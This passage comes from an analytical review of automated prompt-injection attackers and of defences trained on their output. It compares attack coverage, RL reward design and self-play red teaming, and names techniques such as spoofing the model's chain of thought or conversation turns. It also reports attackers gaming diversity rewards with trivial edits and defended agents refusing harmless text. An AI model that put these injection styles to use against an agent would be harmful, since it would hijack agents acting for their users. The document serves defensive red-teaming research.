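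The seed lowers AUTOPI's technique count in this comparison. It broke 98 scenarios on the first attempt, and AUTOPI did not search those scenarios further, so about a quarter of the refined sweep's successes are one text with different goals filled in. On the remaining scenarios, with 132 successes for each method, the refined sweep has 26.0 techniques and PIMiner has 20.8.

Text length has the opposite effect. The median successful text is 31 words for the sweep, 112 for PIMiner and 219 for CtH, and longer texts have room for more techniques. With only eight successes each, PIMiner shows 14.3 techniques and the refined sweep 10.1. AUTOPI leads from about 60 successes on. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether a developer trains on a few attacks or on hundreds.

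The embedding check gave mixed results. With an encoder instructed to represent how a text persuades, the refined sweep and PIMiner tie on the Vendi score at 9.7. With a general encoder, PIMiner scores 13.9 and no version of AUTOPI scores above 11.8. Without the scenarios that the seed breaks, the refined sweep leads with both encoders. Overall, AUTOPI's texts seem at least as varied as PIMiner's and clearly more varied than those of AutoDojo, which comes last among the adaptive attackers with both encoders.

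Judged against one author's labels for 64 texts, a single labelling call got 89% of its sub-technique labels right and found 87% of the sub-techniques present. Voting among three calls should improve on this, but the count of 78 sub-techniques is still less reliable than the count of 31 techniques. The safety filter also removed broken scenarios from the count unevenly, with 103 of the 123 belonging to PIMiner and CtH.

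The writing model also didn't always produce the kind of attack the prompt requested. Among 132 labelled successes of the plain sweep, 73% matched the requested sub-technique, 78% the requested technique and 85% the requested class. Part of AUTOPI's coverage therefore comes from successful attacks in categories other than the ones requested.

### Small numbers on a hardened model

Damianakis and Psounis report that the refined sweep had a 20% to 50% higher success rate than its rivals against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and 25% to 400% higher class coverage, but the counts behind these percentages are very small. Out of 97 scenarios, the refined sweep broke six, CtH and PIMiner five each, and the seed alone four. AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it could run.

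The refined sweep leads in variety because of two successes. The seed's text already covers three of the six classes, and the two scenarios the sweep added cover two more. AutoDojo's four successes all use the same text, the bare goal with no style. The budgets were also unequal, with up to 529 attempts for AUTOPI, 100 for CtH and 30 for AutoDojo. One more lucky success for any attacker could reverse the order, so these results provide almost no evidence about which attacker is better at finding weaknesses in a strong model.

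### What the sweep added to seed refinement

Combining AUTOPI's own runs gives the most direct evidence on whether diverse search finds failures that success-only search misses. Seed refinement, which rewrites one strong text, broke 68.2% of AgentDojo scenarios (about 647). The sweeps, which searched 132 sub-techniques with refinement, broke about 23 scenarios that seed refinement had missed, raising the combined total to 70.6% (670).

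This is because seed refinement had already broken roughly 94% of the 407 or so scenarios that the refined sweep broke. On this benchmark and model, the standard style also breaks nearly every scenario that an unusual style breaks.

Even the 23 extra scenarios may not be due to variety. Seed refinement was still improving when it stopped, rising from 67.0% at 529 attempts to 68.2% at 601. At that pace, another 144 attempts would have reached 70.6%. The pace would probably have slowed, but the sweep had up to 529 attempts to add the same amount. A second reason for doubt is that CtH broke 87.4% of scenarios within 100 attempts, about 160 more scenarios than all of AUTOPI's runs together, and nearly all of its successes used the same claim of authority. Many scenarios that AUTOPI failed to break were vulnerable to a better-written version of a familiar style.

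Variety added more where the seed was weak. IPI Arena is a benchmark of 41 scenarios built from a public attack competition, and AgentDojo's unchanged seed broke none of them. With equal computing time, seed refinement broke 11 and the refined sweep broke 14. Together they broke 16. CtH broke 15 and PIMiner 16, but the refined sweep broke two scenarios that neither of those methods did. With so few scenarios, these differences are only suggestive.

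These results don't settle whether the extra styles matter to a developer who repairs the agent. The number of broken scenarios measures how vulnerable the agent is today, but the sweep's unusual attacks might be the ones that still work after the agent has been trained to resist the familiar ones. Damianakis and Psounis came close to testing this when they took one successful injection from each of the 670 broken scenarios and replayed it once, unchanged, against three defences that restrict what the agent may do. On the 351 scenarios that all three defences support, 7.7% of the injections still worked against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. The defences also lowered the agent's success rate on its ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

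An attacker who adapted to the defences would succeed more often, so these rates are lower bounds. The paper doesn't separate the surviving attacks by technique or by the run that produced them. If most of them came from the sweep, that would be the first direct evidence that the sweep's variety persists after a repair.

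## Trained attackers and what varied attacks do for defences

A developer with a collection of successful attacks can restrict what the agent may do, as Progent, DRIFT and ROPE do, or train the model to resist them. Large developers now train their models on attacks that other models write. Many of the strongest attacker models were trained with reinforcement learning, so the variety of the attacks they supply as training data depends on what the attacker was rewarded for.

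### Why a reward for success narrows an attacker

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earned a reward. *Learning to Inject* (Chen et al., 2026) treats an injection as a series of decisions, one per token. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, receives the payload goal and the user's task and writes the injection. It is rewarded only after an agent has read the finished text, based on whether the attack worked and how well the agent did its ordinary task. The objective does not reward the attacker for writing texts that differ from its earlier ones.

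Suppose an attacker knows two styles. Style A works in 60% of attempts and style B in 40%, and the attacker uses A for a share p of its texts. Its expected success rate per attempt is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest at p = 1. The best attacker by this measure never uses B. Mode collapse is therefore the correct solution to the problem that the training sets.

Learning from small samples speeds up the collapse. RL-Hammer, the attacker in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, is trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It writes several injections for the same scenario, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. In He, Wang and colleagues' formulation, an injection earns a reward of 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and finishes the user's task, and 0 otherwise.

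If one of eight injections succeeds, the average is 1/8. The successful text is 7/8 above the average and each failure is 1/8 below it. The update pushes the attacker strongly towards the successful text and slightly away from the other seven, even if one of them used a style that would have worked on another try. The next group then contains more texts like the successful one.

*Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on a defence, gives the settings of one re-run of this recipe. The attacker starts as Llama 3.1 8B and trains on 310 InjecAgent cases for 1,240 steps of 80 runs each, or about 99,000 runs. The KL penalty, which would discourage the attacker from drifting away from its starting model, has a weight of zero. The starting model could write in many styles, but nothing in the training preserves a style that the attacker has stopped using.

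### Paying for variety

The usual repair is to add a second term to the reward:

total reward = success + λ · diversity

The weight λ sets how much success the attacker should give up for variety. If diversity in the two-style example is the entropy of the mix, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the best mix satisfies p/(1 − p) = exp(0.2/λ).

| λ | Share of texts in style A | Success rate per attempt |
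|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52% |

A small weight on diversity brings style B back with little loss of success, and a large one lowers success by eight points. In practice, the success and diversity rewards also vary on different scales, so one can dominate the other. He, Wang and colleagues normalise each reward separately before weighting it, and give success a larger weight than diversity.

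A real attacker doesn't have two labelled styles, so training needs some way to measure difference. One option is to reward each new text for differing from the attacker's past texts. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), a study of trained jailbreak attackers, these rewards encourage variety at first but weaken as training continues. This may be because, once there are thousands of past texts, a slight variant and a new idea are about equally far from their average.

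*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel et al., OpenAI, 2024) trains an attacker on a varied set of goals, each pairing an instruction with criteria for judging whether an attack achieved it. For each training example, the attacker's prompt contains one goal's instruction and a sample attack, and that goal's criteria determine the reward. Because the goal changes between examples, the attacker can't keep earning reward by reaching the same easy one. MAP-Elites variants that pick a cell before writing the text work on the same principle.

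An attacker given varied goals can still use one style for all of them. Beutel and colleagues therefore reward variety as well as success, and they measure attack style with embeddings. Their experiments include indirect prompt injection, but the style score is uncertain (0.56 ± 0.15 for one version of the attacker), so a modest difference between two versions would be hard to confirm. The work is also almost two years old, so it is weak evidence of how current agents would respond.

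Measuring diversity with an embedding also gives the attacker an easier way to earn the reward than finding a new style of attack. Suppose a familiar injection works in 90% of attempts and a new style in 20%, and the diversity term adds 0.5 for any text the encoder places far from earlier ones. The new style scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while the familiar injection with an unrelated opening sentence scores 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so training will favour the familiar injection. When Wen and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer's attackers for diversity, the attackers likewise inflated their diversity scores with case changes and irrelevant openings. A developer who trained on the output would be training mostly on one attack.

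### Many defenders instead of a diversity term

OpenAI's current attacker approaches variety differently. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that learns by self-play, in which attackers and defenders train at the same time. Each round works as follows:

1. The program draws a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of many defender models.
2. It picks a place for the injection, such as one tool result, and a payload goal.
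3. The attacker writes a draft to a file and tests it with a tool that runs the defender and returns the transcript. It can revise the draft many times.
4. Automatic checks look for anything that a real outsider couldn't do. An attack that fails them earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for finishing the user's task and resisting.

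In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were also more prone to collapse, and they did worse against models they hadn't trained on. Wallace and colleagues found that adding many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's weakness.

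This works without any diversity term because it changes which attacker succeeds most often. Suppose one defender falls to style A in 90% of attempts and never to B, and another falls to B in 90% and never to A. An attacker that knows only one style succeeds 45% of the time on average across the two defenders. An attacker that tests a draft to identify the defender before choosing a style succeeds up to 90% of the time. Surface edits earn no reward, because the attacker is rewarded only for success.

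The attacker has an incentive to vary its attacks only as far as the defenders differ. If every defender shares a weakness, one universal attack still earns the most reward. GPT-Red trained against OpenAI's own past models, which probably have more in common with each other than with another company's models.

Self-play also produces variety over time. Wallace and colleagues saw attackers find a strategy, then move on to another as the defender learned to resist it. In their test, later versions of the attacker were generally better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so forgetting older strategies, which an archive would prevent, doesn't seem to have been a serious problem.

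The direct evidence for variety comes from a run against nine fixed defenders. Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that worked on one defender and replayed them against the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which they took as a sign that the attacker had found diverse strategies. But the attacks could also have failed to transfer because the attacker used one style and tuned its wording to each defender. The replay shows that the attacks were specialised, but not how many styles the attacker used.

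Wallace and colleagues claim that their finished attacker is strongly diverse, based on "qualitative inspection". They also print eight randomly chosen attacks, at least three of which imitate the model's own reasoning and would probably count as structural spoofing in PIAtlas. Eight examples are too few to show that the attacker's diversity has collapsed, but labelling and counting thousands of attacks would settle the question.

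### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

*GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the competition behind IPI Arena, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of the gap comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the humans with a single attack and did much better once it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that human attackers may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

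OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. To test whether this training generalised, Wallace and colleagues ranked attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held back one dataset from each kind of task and left agentic coding out of the training. On the held-out sets, the model's success rate as a defender rose above 50% and reached 89% on the best one. In the replica competition, GPT-Red's attack success rate, averaged over attempts, fell below 4%. After correcting one grading error, Wallace and colleagues found that none of the human-written attacks from the original competition worked on GPT-5.6.

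An attack that GPT-Red found during its training is the best argument for looking for new styles. The planted text imitates the model's own chain of thought, so the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted the direct form of this attack, in which the attacker writes the message itself, 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 resisted it 95.9% of the time. OpenAI could not train against this style until it had been found.

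It is unclear how much variety contributed to the overall gains, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red. A controlled experiment found that defenders became more robust when they trained against self-play attackers than when they trained against prompted models that didn't learn. This supports using trained attackers in general, but isolating the effect of variety would require comparing defenders trained against two learned attackers of equal strength, one with a narrow range of attacks and one with a broad range.

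GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks and much of the test. If it never uses a style of attack, GPT-5.6 isn't trained against that style and the evaluation doesn't reveal the gap. The human attacks are an independent check, but people wrote them for older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6.

### Google's reward for new techniques

Google DeepMind rewards its automated attacker for finding fundamentally different manipulation techniques and gives no credit for new wordings, according to Damianakis and Psounis's description of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety and Security Report* (2026).

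The report is also the source of the Gemini figures. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 60% of scenarios survived a general attacker that had 150 attempts per scenario, and 36% survived an attacker restricted to turn injection. Turn injection is a form of structural spoofing in which planted text imitates a new turn of the conversation.

Out of 100 scenarios, the general attacker broke 40 and the restricted one broke 64, so the general attacker missed at least 24 that turn injection could break. It may have missed as many as 60, because the two attackers may have broken only four of the same scenarios. Between 0% and 36% of the scenarios therefore survived both attackers. If Google published which scenarios each attacker broke, readers could calculate the exact figure.

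The narrower of the two attackers exposed the problem, so this evidence doesn't simply favour variety. A search with a turn-injection cell in its archive would have found the same weakness only if it had made enough attempts in that cell.

### What developers' figures can show without a shared list

Neither company publishes the categories it uses to tell attacks apart. Google rewards new techniques, so it must have some rule for deciding what is new, but readers can't tell whether that rule would count a fake error message and a fake status report as one technique or two. OpenAI relies on inspection and on transfer between its own models. The two accounts don't give enough information to calculate coverage or to tell whether GPT-Red or Google's attacker finds more ways to hijack an agent.

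Their results are more informative about changes within one company's set-up. If attackers converge on a few styles against one defender but use a wider range against many, that difference is meaningful even without an agreed list of styles. A failure to break the model is harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know what the attacker tried.

Longer documents don't necessarily solve this. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's 217-page report, the blogger thezvi calls the model's resistance to prompt injection world class but complains that many scores in the report were impossible to interpret. Thezvi also objects that Google changes which older model it compares Argon with, so that Argon always wins.

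Developers have good reason to keep working injections private. They could instead publish how many successes fall under each class of a public taxonomy, which would reveal far less than the texts and still show outsiders which classes the attacker never used.

Anthropic has reported a gap of this kind across host contexts. As Damianakis and Psounis recount the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, training to recognise injections in tool results left early versions of the model more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A test that varied only attack style within tool results would have missed this weakness and shown steady progress.

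### Training on two templates

He, Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on injections. They added injections from RL-Hammer, which clustered on two templates, to a training set of fixed attack templates for Qwen3-4B. After training, the model resisted the attacks it had trained on, but the success rate of one attack family it hadn't trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis cite this rise as a sign that narrow attacks leave a defender exposed.

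The other results from the same model make the picture more complicated:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen InjecAgent attack family, attack success | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| All unseen fixed attacks, attack success | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Evolutionary search, attack success | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User's task completed under attack | 44.5% | 40.8% |
| User's task completed with no attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

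Overall, attacks the model had never seen succeeded much less often after the training. Only one family succeeded more often, and its five-point rise could be chance. The test set had 420 attacked cases, and even if all of them had come from this family, the rise would be only about 1.6 standard errors.

He, Wang and colleagues also compare the trained model with the untrained one. To attribute the rise to the two templates, they would need a second model trained on the same number of more varied attacks, or at least one trained on the fixed templates without the additions. The rise is consistent with their explanation that the model learned to recognise particular patterns, but it doesn't establish it.

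The loss of usefulness is larger. With no attack present, the trained model's completion rate on the user's tasks was 12 points lower. A model that learns to reject certain patterns may also reject harmless text that resembles them. Some of the drop in attack success may occur because the model completes fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

### Rewarding strategies that the archive can't explain

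He, Wang and colleagues responded with an attacker that earns a reward for unfamiliar strategies. It compares descriptions of how injections work, so an attacker should gain less from changing the wording. (This is the generator of training data for their defence, RETA, and is separate from the OpenEvolve attacker that tested it.)

The method first builds a vocabulary of known strategies. For each injection that works, a language model names the strategy and briefly explains how the text presents the attacker's goal. An encoder turns each explanation into a vector. Dictionary learning then finds a small set of vectors, called primitives, from which it can rebuild all the others. A language model describes each primitive in words. One primitive covers texts that falsely present the current task as finished and then reset the instructions, and another covers texts that disguise the goal as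 an item of workflow data.

When the attacker writes a new injection, the method encodes its strategy explanation as x and looks for weights z over the primitives V:

minimise ½ ‖x − Vz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large weights, which leaves most of them at zero. A judge model reads the descriptions of up to five selected primitives and rates from 1 to 5 how well they explain the new injection. The diversity reward is larger when they explain less of it. An injection that only combines the two primitives above would earn a small reward, even if the combination were new.

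Every 50 training steps, the method learns a new dictionary that includes successful strategies the old one explained poorly. This resembles a quality-diversity archive with learned descriptors, but it has no cells or elites, and a novelty reward keeps the search from settling on a few strategies. The attacker could still game this reward, though less easily than one based on embeddings of raw text, because a language model writes the strategy record and the attacker could learn to write texts that get unusual descriptions. The attacker also trains against the undefended model, so its successes may include few attacks that would work against a hardened one, as the transfer results for Rainbow Teaming suggest.

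He, Wang and colleagues compared a run with this reward to one without it. They divided each run into five phases, trained a fresh copy of the defender on each phase's attacks, and tested that copy on ChatInject, an attack family that none of the phases had used. They measured variety by scoring how well a separate, fixed dictionary of known strategies explained the attacks, with a lower score meaning less familiar attacks.

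| | Familiarity, first → last phase | Success of unseen attack, first → last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Without the diversity reward | 0.797 → 0.860 | 20% → 25% |
| With the diversity reward | 0.777 → 0.659 | 50% → 20% |

The reward clearly changed what the attacker wrote. Its attacks moved away from known strategies with the reward and drifted towards them without it. The effect on the defender is less certain. In the run with the reward, the unseen attack's success rate fell from 50% after the first phase to 20% at the end, but in the run without it the rate was already 20% after the first phase. The two runs' attacks were about equally familiar in that phase, so their familiarity doesn't explain the 30-point difference. If chance differences between training runs can be that large, a final gap of five points is weak evidence that the reward affected the defender.

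With the complete RETA defence, the attack success rate per scenario averaged 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other over six adaptive attackers, and no attacker reached 10%. With 40 scenarios per attacker, those averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 tests. But RETA also trains the model to reason, before each action, about whether its planned tool calls follow from the user's request.

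When He, Wang and colleagues added only that reasoning to the model trained on the narrow attacks, the success rate of the unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.19%, and that of the evolutionary search fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. The model also recovered about five points of ordinary usefulness. In this case, teaching the defender to check something different had a larger measured effect against unfamiliar attacks than training it on more varied ones.

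### Evidence from jailbreak training

Training experiments on jailbreaks are older. In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on prompts from Rainbow Teaming archives, paired with safe answers. The success rate of prompts from held-out archives fell from over 90% to below 1%. When they ran the search again against the fine-tuned model, however, about 40% of the new archive's prompts succeeded, which is still less than half the original rate. The fresh search is the better test of protection against new attacks, because held-out archives from the same search closely resemble the training data.

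Neither figure isolates the effect of variety, because Samvelyan and colleagues compared the model before and after training. Training on the same number of prompts from a single-objective attacker might have worked nearly as well. Varied collections are also often larger, and extra data can improve a defender regardless of how varied the data is.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), by Dabas and colleagues, breaks jailbreaks down into skills, the reusable components from which people build attacks, using the kind of dictionary that He, Wang and colleagues later adapted to injections. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary, with the amount of training data fixed, robustness to unseen jailbreaks improved as the data covered more skills. This is the best support so far for the claim that variety itself helps a defender.

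The explanation is that later attacks often reuse and recombine skills from earlier ones. If so, a defender trained on each component would be partly prepared for new combinations of them, but less prepared for an attack built on a new component. Damianakis and Psounis cite a related finding from the HarmBench benchmark that adversarial training protected models least against attacks unlike the one used in training.

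Results on jailbreaks may not carry over to injections. A model can handle a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that meets an injection must ignore it and still finish the user's task. Training on more varied injections could teach an agent to treat more kinds of ordinary text as suspect, and He, Wang and colleagues' results show how much usefulness can drop even with narrow data. Any test on injections therefore has to measure completed user tasks as well as attacks.

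A defender trained on narrow data can pass a test on unseen attacks if the attacks in the test don't adapt. SecAlign, a defence from 2025, fine-tuned models on two simple types of injection, and its paper reported that they resisted stronger, unseen attacks. Nasr and colleagues later used their evolutionary search to break its successor, Meta SecAlign, in 96% of scenarios.

Damianakis and Psounis released AUTOPI's attacks and recommend them as training data, but they did not train a defender. They leave for future work a comparison between defenders trained on AUTOPI's attacks and defenders trained on its rivals' attacks, with matched training budgets and adaptive attacks held out for the test. The two collections would also have to be equal in size and strength, since a defender can learn little from attacks it already resists. The test attacks should come from neither source, because otherwise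 the result would favour whichever collection they resembled more.
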